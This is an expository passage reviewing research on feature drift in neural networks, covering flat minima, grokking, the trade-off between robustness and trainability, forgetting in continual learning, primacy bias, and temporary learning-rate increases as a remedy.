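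Ratzon and colleagues found that features kept changing after the network had reached the flat region. The share of active units settled, but the positions each unit responded to continued to shift. Moving the weights along a flat direction does not change the loss, so noise can carry them along it indefinitely. Flatness can therefore protect a network's performance while allowing its features to drift. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) showed that the noise from training on random samples is enough to cause such drift, and that the drift is slower for inputs the network sees more often.

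Performance also depends on the rest of the network adjusting as features drift. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a simulation in which the hidden layer drifted, but error on new data stayed low because the output weights continually adjusted. When the researchers froze the output weights and let the hidden layer drift without a learning signal, performance got much worse. A fixed probe, or any other method that relies on a feature staying in the same place, would have the same problem.

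### When features need to change

A solution that resists change may also be harder to train further. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, studied this trade-off in a model whose hidden units have lower and upper limits on their activity. Suppose a unit switches on when its total input exceeds 0, and that input is currently −3. Noise that changes the input by 1 leaves the unit off, so the output does not change. A small training step has no effect either, so the gradient gives no information about how to improve.

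When Natrajan and Fitzgerald allowed large weights, solutions with many unresponsive units filled most of the available weight space, so random drift led to solutions that were more robust but harder to train. With tighter limits on the weights, other kinds of solution could become more common. The slow learning of the high-volume transformer in *The Grokked Illusion* is consistent with the same trade-off between robustness and ease of training, although that network has no upper limit on its hidden activity. To restore learning, Natrajan and Fitzgerald moved units back into their responsive range for each new input before training on it.

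Feature learning, which grokking needs on modular addition, can make networks forget more when tasks change. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, varied how far networks could change their features, from fully lazy to fully rich training. Richer training gave lower error when the networks had all of CIFAR-10 at once. When they learned its classes in successive groups, they did best at about a tenth of the richest setting, and forgetting rose sharply beyond that. High feature learning helped only when the tasks were very similar. Graldi and colleagues also found that extra width reduced forgetting only when it made training lazier, which explains why earlier studies of width had disagreed.

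Lyle and colleagues start from the opposite problem, in which early features last too long. A network trained first on part of a dataset often ends up less accurate than one trained on all the data from the start, an effect called primacy bias. Lyle and colleagues compare the leftover features to those of a network that has memorised its training data but not yet grokked. Both sets of features fit the data the network has trained on, and both need replacing.

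They tested the same remedy that had induced grokking, a temporary rise in the effective learning rate. They trained image networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 on the full dataset. When they held down the weight norm and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, the networks reached the same final accuracy regardless of how much of the data the first stage had used.

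This remedy would be harder to apply in a flat basin, because plain gradient descent needs a higher learning rate to leave one. Flatness protects useful features, but it also protects obsolete ones, including those of a flat memorising solution.

The higher rate also has to be temporary, because a network needs small steps to refine what it has learned. In Atari games, where an agent's data change as it improves, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped in some games and made training unstable in others. Agents that trained many times on each batch of experience did best when the researchers raised the rate repeatedly for the first 40 million frames and then kept it low.
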